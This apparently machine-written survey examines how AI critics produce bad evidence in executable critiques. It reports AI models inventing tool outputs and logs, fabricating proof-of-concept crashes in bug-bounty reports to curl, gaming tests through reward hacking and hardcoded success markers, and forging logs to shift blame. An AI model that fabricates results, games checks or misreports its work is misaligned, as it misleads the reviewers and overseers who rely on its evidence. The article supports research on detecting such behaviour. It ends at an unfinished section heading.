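# Gaming and fabrication of evidence in AI-generated executable critiques

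## What an executable critique has to prove

An executable critique is a claim that a piece of work has a fault, together with something a person can run to see the fault, such as a failing test, an input that crashes a program, or a script with its output. Here, the critic is a language model, and the target is the work it criticizes, which may be a program, an experiment or an answer to a question. Most executable critiques so far concern software, but some concern experiments and research code.

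The runnable part of a critique is meant to let the checker, the person who decides whether to accept the critique, judge it without having to trust the model that wrote it. But that model usually supplies the runnable part as well.

### From prose to things that run

Early critics wrote only prose. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models at OpenAI to comment on the flaws in summaries, and people who saw the comments found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. The motive was scalable oversight, which Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) define in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* as the ability to supervise models reliably in a way that keeps working once the models pass broadly human-level performance. In practice, the term covers any method by which people supervise AI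 work that they could not judge unaided. A critic helps with this only if its comments are easier to judge than the work itself. Saunders and colleagues call this a key assumption and give the example of a bug in code, which is easier to verify than to find.

The assumption is shaky for prose. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that reads a question and an answer (mostly code) and returns comments attached to quoted passages. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. But the critics also reported bugs that did not exist, and longer critiques, which covered more real problems, were more likely to contain invented ones. McAleese and colleagues worried that contractors would struggle to validate critiques that made obscure claims.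 During training they addressed this by paying contractors to plant bugs in the code, so that the people rating the critiques already knew one fault to look for, an advantage nobody has when the target is new.

An unfounded objection in fluent prose can persuade a model to abandon a correct answer. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes a reviewer model that rejected the right answer to a geometry problem, 17, by citing a theorem about the nine-point circle. The model under review accepted the objection and changed its answer to 7. The example was chosen because it illustrates the mechanism clearly, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

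Having a second model judge the critique is only a limited safeguard. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) warns that the judge may take on the bias of the report it reads. Organising the evidence better doesn't solve the problem either. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) sort the evidence about a program change into testimony (the coding agent's own account, including test output it reports), structured evidence (organised by a pipeline but not checked) and grounded evidence (backed by a check that the pipeline itself ran). On a set of 32 changes, GPT-4.1 with structured evidence rejected 91% of the defective changes but also 86% of the acceptable ones, which suggests that the structured evidence mostly made it more likely to reject any change.

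Evidence from an actual check can be much more precise, but it catches fewer of the real errors. *ProofPatch* (2026) tests whether mathematical statements translated into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, are faithful to the originals. On graduate-level statements, a language-model judge flagged 78 translations as unfaithful, and 40 of them were. Machine-checked evidence flagged eight, and seven of them were. Across the whole collection, however, the machine-checked evidence caught only about 8% of the unfaithful translations, while the judge caught 87%. Requiring runnable proof for every objection would therefore discard many true ones.

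Security researchers call the runnable part of an executable critique a proof of concept, or PoC. It is a script, input or command sequence meant to trigger the claimed fault in the target. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AnyPoC* that a model's bug report remains a hypothesis without a PoC, and that the human labour of validating hypotheses limits how many bugs such models can usefully find. The blog post *Vulnerability Finding and PoCs* likewise argues, from the defender's side, that critics that deliver only text overload reviewers with false reports, whereas the PoC for a false report will not trigger anything.

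Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, put the trade-off into a formula for OpenAI's automated code reviewer. The reviewer should raise a finding only when this quantity is worth having:

$$p\,s - h - (1 - p)\,f$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the finding is correct, $s$ the loss that a correct finding prevents, $h$ the effort of having a person verify it, and $f$ the damage from a false alarm, which is a critique that claims a fault the target does not have. Runnable evidence should raise $p$, because the critic can drop what it fails to demonstrate, and lower $h$. Trębacz and colleagues found that a model with access to the whole code base and the ability to execute code caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. But the blog post's reasoning also requires that a PoC that seems to trigger a fault really does. Zhao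 and colleagues write that "a bad PoC is worse than no output".

### Claim, witness and verifier

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, give the arrangement a formal definition. They want to compare models on questions too hard for people to grade, but the definitions fit any critic. Take a question $q$ and an answer $a$. A witness $w$ is an object that certifies an error in $a$ and that someone can verify from a local excerpt of $a$, without judging the whole. Counterexamples, failing tests and internal contradictions all qualify. A verifier $V$ is an agent with a budget $B$, say thirty minutes of a person's time, and a procedure

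$$\text{Check}_V(w; q, a, B) \in \{\text{upheld}, \text{rejected}, \text{unresolved}\}.$$

A critique pairs a critic's claim $c$ with a witness $w$ that gives the verifier enough to judge the claim. The critique is valid if the procedure returns "upheld". In an executable critique, the witness is the thing to run plus its recorded result, and the verifier may be either the checker or a validator. A validator is a program or second model that accepts or rejects the evidence before a person sees it.

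Marro and colleagues require the verifier to be sound, meaning that it never upholds an invalid witness. If the verifier is sound, an upheld critique shows that the answer is wrong, but the absence of one shows only that the critics who tried did not refute the answer. In practice, neither people nor validators are guaranteed to be sound. If a busy checker accepts a fabricated log, for example, a verifier has upheld an invalid witness within its budget.

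The formula also has a smaller gap. The check does not take the claim $c$ as an input, so a verifier could uphold a witness that exposes a real error even if the critic's claim describes a different one. This hardly matters for ranking models, since the answer is wrong either way, but a researcher could spend a week trying to repair the fault the critic named when the witness had exposed a different one.

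The idea of checking evidence instead of trusting its producer is much older than language models. Guo and colleagues trace it to proof-carrying code, in which an untrusted program comes with a certificate that a machine can check, and to certifying algorithms, which output a witness along with each result. Those certificates are checked against a fixed formal rule, but a test written by a critic contains the critic's guess about what should happen, and its result also depends on files, settings and libraries that aren't shown in any excerpt. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a survey, therefore treats building a test that runs and justifying its oracle, the part that states the expected result, as separate problems.

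### Four questions about the evidence

The following example is constructed; no real experiment or critic lies behind it. A research team trains a text classifier and evaluates it with a test file of 2,000 items. A critic claims that 312 of the 2,000 also appear in the training data, so that the reported accuracy partly reflects memorisation. It attaches a script that ends with these lines:

```
shared = [x for x in test_items if x in train_items]
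assert len(shared) == 0, f"{len(shared)} test items also in training data"
```

An assertion stops the program with an error when its condition is false. The critic quotes this output:

```
AssertionError: 312 test items also in training data
```

The checker has to be able to answer yes to four questions before the output can support the conclusion that 15.6% of the test file is compromised.

| Question | How the data-overlap critique could fail it |
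|---|---|
| Did a run produce the quoted output? | The critic never ran the script and made up the error line, including the figure of 312. |
| Did the run exercise the real target? | The training file would not load, so the script used a stand-in file that the critic had written. |
| Did it fail because of the claimed fault? | The script's loader turned 312 test items into empty strings, which matched an empty line in the training file. |
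| Does the behaviour breach a requirement that matters? | The overlap is real, but the team's evaluation code drops repeated items before it computes the reported accuracy. |

Evidence that fails the check is discredited, but the claim remains open, because the critic may have invented the log even if the overlap exists. Zhao and colleagues include this in their problem statement, where a valid PoC implies a valid report but a valid report does not imply a valid PoC. Even a real failure can prove less than the critique claims. The assertion fails if a single item is shared, so confirming that the script fails does not confirm the reported count of 312 shared items.

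Each of these questions comes from research on software bugs, though no single definition contains all four. Zhao and colleagues have a separate agent re-execute every PoC because the agent that wrote it may have hallucinated the results. When they grade PoCs by hand, they reject standalone programs that merely imitate the target and PoCs whose errors are unrelated to the bug. They also reject a PoC that relies on internal functions, invalid input or an unrealistic set-up when ordinary use could trigger the same bug.

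Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, who audit code that AI agents submit to benchmarks, state the conditions more formally. Their witness test $t$ must check some requirement $r$ of the task, pass on a reference solution $G$ and fail on the submission $s$:

$$t \text{ checks } r \;\land\; t(G) = \text{pass} \;\land\; t(s) = \text{fail}.$$

Requiring the test to pass on $G$ guards against a wrong expectation, which would make the test fail on correct code too. Tying it to a requirement guards against penalising a submission for differing from the reference in ways the requirements don't cover. A failing test is easy to obtain if any difference from the reference counts. Yao and colleagues point to an earlier tool, PatchDiff, that looked for behavioural differences between submissions and reference solutions; reviewers could confirm only 28.6% of the differing submissions as incorrect.

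All of this is harder to prove for experiments. They rarely come with a reference solution, and the data-overlap critic relies on a convention of the field, that no test item may appear in the training data, which may not appear anywhere in the team's code. It is still possible to check precisely whether a critique tests the right target. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reviews research papers and runs their code. The system counts a run as evidence about a claim only if the run uses the same dataset and split, the same metric computed in the same way, and the same evaluated model as the claim. A script that compares last month's version of the test file with this month's training file would fail that condition, even though both files are genuine.

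### Where bad evidence comes from

Some bad evidence comes from honest error, as when a critic misreads the target or writes a test based on its own misunderstanding. Guo and colleagues describe a coding agent that had to make Django, a web framework, reject values other than true and false in a certain kind of query. The agent added a guard and its own test, but Python treats the integer 1 as equal to true, so the guard still let 1 through and the official test still failed. A critic that made the same kind of mistake would write a test that runs without error but checks the wrong thing.

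Coding agents also seem biased towards reporting success. Zhao and colleagues gave two general-purpose agents 96 bug reports known to be false and told them to produce a valid proof of concept (PoC) or report that none was possible. Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, offered a PoC for 92 of them, and Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, for 82. Some of these were presumably ordinary mistakes, though the counts don't show how many. But mistakes alone would be an odd explanation for how rarely the agents reported that no PoC was possible, which was the correct answer every time.

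Bad evidence can also come from optimisation against a checker, whether a person or a program. Saunders and colleagues warned in 2022 that if human evaluators do not check carefully, a model might learn to produce work that looks good to them but is flawed in ways that exploit their biases. McAleese and colleagues fitted a reward model to contractors' ratings of critiques and then trained the critic to score well on it. If the raters in such a scheme were impressed by a quoted log and never reran it, training would favour impressive logs, true or not. Yao and colleagues give an example from a coding agent, where the checker was a program. The official tests for a task compared only the lengths of two compressed streams, and the agent's code cut the end off one stream to make it shorter, so it was no longer a valid compressed file.

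Zhao and colleagues use "reward hacking" for much of this. Strictly, the term means satisfying a measure of success without doing what the measure stands for, which fits the truncated file better than an honest misreading of Python. "Gaming" is the looser everyday word, and neither word implies intent. A critic can game a check without planning to deceive, because training or repeated attempts kept whatever passed. The checker who receives a false "312" cannot tell from the output which of these processes produced it. The difference affects the remedy, because an independent second test will expose many honest errors, but a critic trained against a fixed check will, if anything, get better at passing it.

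## Invented outputs: logs and results from runs that never happened

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token is a likely continuation of the text before it. Its training text includes many terminal sessions, bug reports and tutorials in which output follows a command. A test result is therefore a likely continuation of a command that runs a test, and the model can write one whether or not anything ran. Stack traces, which list the functions that were active when a program crashed, are easy to imitate because their layout is fixed and a reader can't tell a real memory address from a made-up one.

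An agent's harness, the program that runs the model's commands, should prevent invented outputs. When the model writes a request to run something, the harness pauses the model, runs the command and inserts the real output before the model continues. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested 13 agents in a harness that did not pause them. A model could write a tool call and a final answer in the same reply, and the harness would accept the answer without executing the call. In 0 to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model, agents reported tool results without having executed any call. Gurram attributes most of this to the harness, but the model matters too, since all 13 agents used the same harness and at least one never invented a result. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were well behind the frontier by 2026, and the tools were simulated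 calendars, weather services, medical records and shops.

Training can make invention pay. Suppose a grader gives a critic 1 point for a critique it accepts, 0 for an admission that the script would not run, and a penalty of $L$ points for a log it recognises as invented. If the grader recognises a fraction $d$ of invented logs, inventing one earns on average

$$(1-d) - dL,$$

which beats the honest admission whenever $d < 1/(1+L)$. Without a penalty, invention pays unless the grader catches every fake. With a penalty of 4 points, the grader has to catch at least one fake in five.

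Halstead and Westover looked for the source of such behaviour in the training of o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. In one prompt, they gave the model code and insisted that it carry out the algorithm exactly as written. They report that models sometimes claim to have finished tasks that are beyond them, and that the written reasoning often shows that the deception is intentional. They hypothesise that this results from deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about written rules, though they also list alternatives. In April 2025 Transluce, a non-profit research lab, reported that a pre-release version of the larger o3 claimed to have run Python code when it had no tool for running code.

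### How often it happens

Later studies examine what agents do when they do call a tool and it fails. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents asserted a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding it, in 10 to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's reply included an explicit failure message. Agents that received one reported it honestly. The study also audited nine prompts from production frameworks and found that none specified what an agent should do after a failure. Adding one sentence that named a failure state cut dishonest answers by about a factor of ten.

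*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) points to the same weakness. It found that agents fabricated results less often after repeated failures. Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs and reported the failure honestly in 82.2%, while those that retried once or not at all fabricated in 20.7%. The paper calls the mechanism "silent ingestion", in which the agent accepts damaged data as valid on first contact and builds an answer on it. Half a file is easier to mistake for valid data than a refused permission is, because it can load without any error. A critic can therefore compare a test set with half of a training set and get a result, and may not notice that data is missing.

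The system cards that AI companies publish with new models are less precise. OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), as quoted by R&D World. This confirms that a flagship model of mid-2026 still fabricates results, but it doesn't give a rate. Anthropic used Claude to screen 886 everyday coding sessions of a near-final Claude Mythos 5. The most frequent of six recurring failures was stating an unverified guess as fact, which turned up 41 times, or in at most 4.6% of sessions. Most unverified guesses are presumably less serious than an invented log.

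Coding assistants also forge logs in ordinary use. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) counts 53 reported incidents in which an assistant forged digital evidence, such as terminal logs or data fields. In one, an agent caused a crash and then invented a history of saved code versions that put the blame elsewhere. These counts don't show how often forgery happens, because nobody counts the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

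None of these figures measures how often critics invent outputs. A critic's prompt is usually an instruction to find a fault, so it implies which output would count as success. That could lead critics to invent outputs more often than agents answering questions about the weather, but this is a guess until someone measures it.

### Three reports to curl

The best-documented inventions in actual critiques come from curl, an open-source program and library for transferring data over networks. The project ran a bug bounty on a platform called HackerOne, paying people who reported security faults. curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg (user name bagder), keeps a public list of *AI slop security reports submitted to curl*, which had 36 entries by November 2025, including the three below. They show what invented evidence looks like, but a person submitted each one, so they can't show how often an AI critic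 working alone would produce it.

In December 2023 the user hackers_ submitted the report *Buffer Overflow Vulnerability in WebSocket Handling* (disclosed in 2024). A buffer overflow occurs when a program writes more data into a block of memory than fits there. hackers_ pointed to a call to `strcpy`, a C function that copies text without checking its length, and gave three steps for reproducing the fault. The third step was an instruction to read the code and observe that it uses `strcpy` without a proper check. The report quotes no output from any run.

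In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, Stenberg recalls a report of an overflow in a `strcpy` call in curl that looked better than the average first submission. He read the code three times before asking where the overflow was supposed to be. The answers led him to realize there was none, and he closed the report that afternoon, though he could not be certain that a language model had written them. According to The Stack, which covered what appears to be the same report, the reporter explained the bug with code that did not exist in curl's main repository, and Stenberg replied that it looked like the reporter's own edit. A later entry on his list concerns the same `strcpy` call. That reporter stated that manual testing had verified every detail and that a working proof of concept existed, but conceded that the code checks the length earlier.

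By May 2025 the evidence was more elaborate. evilginx (2025), in *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit*, claimed that a malicious server could crash curl by making two streams of data depend on each other. The report came with a patch for aioquic, a Python library that can act as such a server, together with a server script, a launch script and this crash:

```
Program received signal SIGSEGV, Segmentation fault.
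0x00007ffff7e3b120 in ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame ()
```

evilginx added that a processor register would hold the value `0x4141414141414141`. That is the letter A eight times over, and the server script sends long runs of the letter A, so a reader who knows about exploits would take the match as a sign that the attacker's data had got into the processor. But the crash stands under the heading "Expected Output". It is a prediction laid out like a log.

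The security researcher Harry Sintonen pointed out that the report refers to functions that do not exist and that its patch modifies imaginary code, so the project could not reproduce the crash. When challenged, evilginx cited other versions of the components, but the identifiers given for them did not exist either. The fake patch also makes the fake log harder to disprove, because anyone whose attempt fails at the first step may blame their own set-up. Sintonen thought that an expert would find the discrepancies, but only after spending some time. According to Gooding (2025), in *AI Slop Is Polluting Bug Bounty Platforms with Fake Vulnerability Reports*, the reporter closed the report and curl chose to publish it.

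Report 3418528, from November 2025, advertises its evidence in the title. biswarup_das (2025), in *Unsafe use of strcpy in Curl_ldap_err2string*, promised "PoC + ASan". ASan is AddressSanitizer, a tool that builds extra checks into a program and prints a detailed report when the program touches memory it should not. A genuine ASan report gives exact addresses and sizes. This one contains the line

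```
WRITE of size XXX at 0xXXXXXXXX by thread T0
```

and, where the calling function should appear, a placeholder for its name. The text opens with a chatbot's remark about tailoring the content to the fields of the submission form.

The claim about the code is also wrong. The report describes `Curl_ldap_err2string` as a function that takes two pieces of text and copies one over the other in three places. In curl's source code, the function of nearly that name takes an error number and contains no `strcpy`. Three such copies appear in other functions of the same file, and they are safe. Each of those functions measures a text of $i$ characters, converts it to another character encoding in a new block of $i + 1$ bytes, and copies the result back over the original, which also occupied $i + 1$ bytes. The recipe could not have produced the crash either, because the file belongs to the version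 of curl for OS/400, an IBM operating system, and biswarup_das builds curl on Linux with `configure` and `make`. According to older curl build notes, OS/400 supports neither tool, and separate scripts compile the program there. The recipe would therefore build an ordinary Linux curl without the file in which the crash supposedly happens.

The last two reports name functions, files and line numbers, which anyone with the source code can look up. Invented results about experiments often lack such details. For example, "312 test items also in training data" is plausible and names no function, so the only way to check it is to run the comparison.

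### Captured output, call logs and reruns

The first remedy is to have the harness produce the log instead of the critic. The critic submits only a script. The harness runs it, writes everything it prints to a file that the critic cannot edit, records whether it ended in an error, and attaches the file to the critique. *PEN-STACK* (2026) applies this idea to agents that help design changes to genomes. Its tool layer copies values directly from tool results. Without the layer, three families of models received 70 requests, each for a quantity that only a tool could supply, and invented values freely. With the layer, the same families invented none on a matched set of 40 requests, a result the paper rightly describes as true by construction.

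Captured output proves that a program printed certain words, which is less than it seems. This script would pass:

```
print("AssertionError: 312 test items also in training data")
raise SystemExit(1)
```

The harness would accurately record the line and the error status, even though the script never opened either data file. A checker has to read the script to notice this, and a longer script could hide the same trick in a helper function. The critic can also misdescribe a genuine log in the surrounding prose.

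A log of tool calls helps catch invented results in a critic's prose. The harness records each command with its arguments and result, and a validator compares the critic's statements with that record. People who see only the answer are poor at spotting inventions. In Gurram's study, three annotators labelled 100 runs and agreed closely, yet in eight cases the majority accepted an answer from an agent that had described a plausible result without executing any tool. The annotators had the task description but no record of the correct values. Gurram's validator checks which tools ran, with which arguments, and whether every value in the answer appears in the right result. On the same 306 runs, it scored Gemini 2.0 Flash at 5.6%, while a crude comparison of text with the task description scored it at 63.4%.

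A complete log can still mislead, because a real call can contain the wrong input. In another experiment, Gurram replaced one argument of an agent's first call with a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester for London, and compared each run with an untouched run of the same task. The share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%, and by 44.7 percentage points where the altered call ran without error. The log of such a run shows a genuine call and a genuine result for the wrong city. If a critic loaded the wrong training file, its log would look just as normal. Gurram's validator catches these cases because it works out from the question which call the agent should have made, but nobody knows the right calls in advance for an open-ended critique. He also tried a much simpler monitor, which uses rules to flag suspicious runs and declines to answer them. It did no better than declining at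 random.

Re-execution is the strongest of the three. Someone other than the critic starts a clean machine or container, installs the recorded version of the target, adds only the files the critic declared, runs the script and compares the result with the one in the critique. Zhao and colleagues assign this job to a separate agent, and HackerOne told The Stack that its own staff try to reproduce each report before passing it on. The HTTP/3 report would fail when the patch did not apply, and the OS/400 report would produce a Linux program with nothing to crash in the named file. The WebSocket report could not be re-executed because it contains nothing to run.

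But a rerun only repeats what the script does. In *[Daniel's week] September 19, 2025*, Stenberg complains of AI slop with "reproducible code that doesn't even use curl", which had arrived twice that week. Such code would pass a rerun on any clean machine, as would the two-line script above.

Research code is also hard to rerun because the clean machine needs the same data, the same library versions and sometimes the same kind of graphics processor. If the team never recorded these, a failed rerun may be due more to that omission than to fabrication by the critic.

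### Honest results that do not repeat

Gurram could check his logs by replaying them. His simulator reproduced all 10,396 stored results, because the tools behind them always return the same output for the same input. He could not do this for the calendar, which several sessions shared and changed as they ran. Many real targets have the same problem. A program may fail only when two processes access the same file at once, and a model may train badly with one random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a run) and well with the next. A critic can therefore report a real failure that does not recur when the checker reruns the test.

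If the fault appears with probability $p$ in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that $n$ reruns all come out clean is $(1-p)^n$. For a fault that shows in one run in five, fourteen clean reruns still occur by chance about 4% of the time:

$$0.8^{14} \approx 0.044.$$

Fourteen is also the smallest number that brings the chance below 5%. Rarer faults need far more.

| Fault shows in | Reruns needed before an all-clean result has less than a 5% chance |
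|---|---|
| 1 run in 2 | 5 |
| 1 run in 5 | 14 |
| 1 run in 20 | 59 |
| 1 run in 100 | 299 |

Even the number of reruns in the last row is practical for a unit test that takes a second, but fourteen reruns of a day-long training run take two weeks in sequence. The reruns must also vary in whatever makes the fault come and go, because fourteen runs with the same fixed seed may only repeat the same result.

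The checker therefore needs to know how often the critic ran its script. Suppose the critic ran it forty times, saw one failure and attached only that log. The best estimate of $p$ is then 1 in 40, so fourteen clean reruns would occur by chance about 70% of the time and would be almost no evidence about whether the log was genuine. A harness that records all forty runs gives the checker this number without extra work. A critic that reports only the failing run has invented nothing, but the checker will still misjudge the evidence.

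In the data-overlap example, the script compares two fixed files and involves no chance, so rerunning it on the same files must give 312 again. If a rerun gives 0, the critic invented the figure, used other files or ran another version of the script. To distinguish these cases, the harness can store a hash of both data files and the script at the time of the first run. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if the contents change. If all three hashes match and the rerun gives 0, the quoted output is almost certainly false.

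Now suppose that the team draws 2,000 new items from a large pool for each evaluation instead of using a fixed test file. If 15.6% of the pool also appears in the training data, the count of shared items will vary between draws with a standard deviation of about 16. A rerun that finds 297 shared items therefore supports the critic, and a checker who insisted on exactly 312 would reject a sound critique. Or suppose that a caching error mixes training items into the test set in only one evaluation in five. The critic may have reported 312 honestly, but a checker who stops after three clean reruns has a 51% chance of missing the fault. If the harness saved the test set that the critic used, the checker can count the shared items in that file once and skip the reruns.

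## Tests that fail for reasons unrelated to the claim

An irrelevant failure occurs when a critic's test really fails, but for a reason other than the claimed fault. Captured output and clean reruns can't expose this problem, because they confirm only that the test fails.

Models write tests that fail for unrelated reasons even when the fault they are testing for exists. Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench*, examined 435 model-written tests that failed to reproduce a real, documented bug. The most common causes were problems with how the tests ran or how the models had written them. Misunderstood requirements were less common. *SWE-Tester* (2026), which is about training models to write bug reproduction tests, likewise attributes tests that fail both before and after the bug is fixed to faulty test logic or syntax.

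In *POC-GYM*, Gezgin, Das and colleagues (2026) had three models write exploits (programs that demonstrate a security fault) for 20 known vulnerabilities in Java projects. Each exploit had to check that the attack had worked and then print the marker `[VULN]`, which served as evidence in place of a failing test. The appendix shows the code of several exploits that printed the marker without exploiting anything.

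### Seven kinds of irrelevant failure

In the simplest case, the set-up is broken and the target code hardly runs. One test for astropy, an astronomy library, never started because the test runner stopped at a command-line option it did not recognise. The error message makes that cause clear, but the problem with a test for Django was harder to spot. According to the bug report, `loaddata`, a command that loads saved data into a database, crashed when a table's name was also an SQL keyword. The model's test also crashed with a database error, but only because the table did not exist, so a checker who expected a database error would have little reason to look further.

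A test can also fail because of bad timing or a mismatched address. Fawcett (2026), in *Rebuild Dossier*, describes a tool that records how a web application behaves and turns the record into tests, which an AI agent then uses to rebuild the application. One test typed into a field before the page had finished attaching its code to the form, so the page lost the text. The agent passed the test by bypassing the framework's input handling, which left the rebuilt application with a workaround for a fault in the test. Another test used the address 127.0.0.1, but the development server trusted only `localhost`. When Fawcett deliberately reintroduced this kind of mismatch, a weaker model edited the application's code or configuration in all three trials, although it suspected the environment each time. Fawcett has since corrected several claims in the report, but none of the corrections concerns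 these examples.

A test can also run properly but compare the result with a wrong expected value. Filippelli and colleagues describe a test for xarray, a library for labelled data, that failed only because it compared `('axis', 'azimuth_time')` with `('azimuth_time', 'axis')`, the same two names in a different order. In one of Fawcett's experiments, the expected value came from a bad measurement. The tool captured an animated counter while it was still counting, with "0" in the recorded text and "104+" in the screenshot. The agent that rebuilt the page wrote "104+" as fixed text, with no counter. A critic that took its expected value from that screenshot would have reported a working counter as broken.

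Some tests never run the target code, only a standalone imitation of it. Older versions of plexus-archiver, a library for handling archive files, allowed a malicious archive to write files outside the folder chosen for extraction. One exploit for this fault defines its own extraction function, labelled in a comment as a simulation of the library's vulnerable logic. The model wrote the fault into this function, and the exploit never runs the library's extraction code, so it would also succeed against the repaired version.

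Other exploits hardcode the outcome, so the evidence appears whatever the target does. A different exploit for plexus-archiver writes a marker file, checks that the file exists and announces success. An exploit for Apache Dubbo, a framework that connects software services, includes its own JavaScript engine, named "FakeJS", and uses it instead of the faulty part of Dubbo. A second Dubbo exploit checks whether the attack created a file, but prints the marker even if the check fails. According to a comment in its code, reaching this point means "we can consider it a successful demonstration".

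The hardcoding can be harder to spot. An exploit for hutool, a collection of Java utilities, passes in the path `../../tmp/malicious.jar!/some/path`, catches any resulting error, and prints `[VULN]` if the error message contains "malicious" or "/tmp/". An ordinary file-not-found error would normally include the path, so it would count as a successful attack.

Misuse of internal functions produces real crashes that no user could cause. Take this constructed example:

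```
def mean_score(scores):      # internal
    return sum(scores) / len(scores)

def report(scores):          # the function users call
    if not scores:
        return "no results"
    return mean_score(scores)
```

A test that calls `mean_score([])` crashes with a division by zero, but `report` never passes it an empty list. Whether this is a fault depends on what the developers promise about `mean_score`. Gezgin and colleagues told the models to start from a realistic public entry point, but one exploit for JeecgBoot, a platform for building web applications, reached the end of the suspected path without running the step where user input was supposed to enter, according to its trace.

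An exploit can also present normal behaviour as a fault. Plexus-utils, another Java library, includes code for running commands. That code mishandled double quotes, so an attacker could insert an extra command into the input. The agreed sign of success was a new file, `/tmp/command-injected`. One exploit used the library to run `touch`, the standard command for creating an empty file, with that path. The library ran the command as designed, the file appeared and the exploit printed `[VULN]` without ever using the quoting flaw. Honest reporters make a similar mistake when they misjudge what the developers intended. Two of the bugs that Zhao and colleagues reported turned out to be intended behaviour, though the developers revised their documentation as a result.

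In the last kind, the test fails because of a real bug other than the one claimed. Suppose that, in the data-overlap example, a fault in the team's sampling script has copied one sentence into the test file 312 times, and that this sentence also appears once in the training data. The critic's script correctly reports 312 shared items, but the main fault is the repetition. If the team deletes the sentence from the training data, the critic's test passes even though 312 of the 2,000 test items are still copies of one sentence.

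All seven kinds can occur in critiques of experiments. The examples below are constructed.

| Kind | How it could look in a critique of an experiment |
|---|---|
| Broken set-up | The critic says that training does not converge, but its run stopped early because the graphics card ran out of memory. |
| Wrong expected value | The test demands an accuracy of exactly 0.8714, and a run with another random seed gives 0.8709. |
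| Standalone copy | The critic rewrites the team's scoring formula in its own script and finds a mistake that only the rewrite contains. |
| Hardcoded outcome | The script prints "results not reproducible" whether or not the two runs agree. |
| Misuse of internal functions | The test passes raw text to a scoring function that, in the team's code, only ever receives lower-case text. |
| Normal behaviour | The model gives two answers to one input because the critic left on dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. |
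| Different real bug | Accuracy drops on new data, as claimed, but because of mislabelled items and not because of memorisation. |

Irrelevant failures are probably harder to recognise in experiments than in programs. A program crash usually comes with an error message and a line number, which help the checker find the cause. An accuracy of 0.8709 comes with neither, and every row of the table could end in a plausible-looking number.

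### PoC-Gym: exploits that miss the vulnerability

Gezgin and colleagues built PoC-Gym, in which a model first turns the description of a vulnerability into a goal, such as creating a certain file, and a check that the goal was reached. A model then receives the description and the affected project's source code and writes a single Java program, which PoC-Gym compiles and runs against the vulnerable version. If the attempt fails, the model receives the reasons and tries again until it succeeds or runs out of attempts.

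In some runs, the model also received a suspected path through the code, from the place where an attacker's input enters to the place where it does damage. A static analysis tool, which examines code without running it, supplied these paths, up to five for each vulnerability. PoC-Gym accepted an exploit in these runs only if

$$\text{exit code} = 0 \;\land\; \text{marker printed} \;\land\; \text{end of the suspected path reached}.$$

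Gezgin and colleagues dropped the third condition in runs without a suspected path. Afterwards, they checked whether the record of code executed by each accepted exploit included the true location of the vulnerability, known from the official repair.

Of 338 runs, 116 produced an accepted exploit, but 51 of those exploits (44%) missed the true location. The other 65 covered 12 of the 20 vulnerabilities. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 with medium reasoning effort, and gpt-oss-20b, a much smaller open model. All three were well behind the frontier by late 2026. The table counts vulnerabilities out of 20 for each model. When a model received several paths for a vulnerability, one accepted exploit was enough to count it.

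| Model | Accepted, no path given | Reached the true location | Accepted, path given | Reached the true location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17 | 8 | 13 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 18 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Without a suspected path, gpt-oss-20b had the most accepted exploits but the fewest that reached the vulnerability, so ranking the models by accepted exploits would have put the worst one first. When the models had to reach the end of a suspected path, the total number of accepted vulnerabilities fell from 52 to 31, but the number with an exploit that reached the true location fell only from 22 to 21. The stricter test therefore seems to have removed mostly bad exploits. But the suspected path may also have helped the models, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

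A wrong path can also lead a model to target the wrong code, as happened with the hutool exploit above. The vulnerability was in how hutool extracted archives, but the tool had selected a path through code that lists the contents of JAR files (packaged Java programs). The exploit followed that path and met the system's conditions without exercising the vulnerable code.

An exploit can also reach the right place and do nothing harmful there. Gezgin and colleagues quote part of the log of an exploit for JeecgBoot that they class as successful. The exploit assembles the text of a database query in its own code, prints it after the words "Vulnerable SQL would be" and checks that the text contains the malicious input it inserted. It then reports that the attack worked, although no query reaches a database in the quoted lines.

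The first version of the paper, from February 2026, also reports a manual inspection that found 71.5% of the exploits invalid, but it is unclear which exploits the percentage covers. The abstract describes an inspection of both successful and failed exploits, while the discussion applies the figure to successful ones. If it covers the 116 accepted exploits, about 83 were invalid and 33 valid, which would mean that only about half of the 65 that reached the true location exploited it. If it also covers failed exploits, it is much weaker evidence about the accepted ones, because PoC-Gym had already rejected some of the invalid exploits. The abstract of the later version replaces the percentage with counts of runs and exploits. The 44% is therefore the safer figure, but it counts only exploits that missed the location, so the share of accepted exploits that proved nothing is probably higher.

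### AnyPoC: true and false reports

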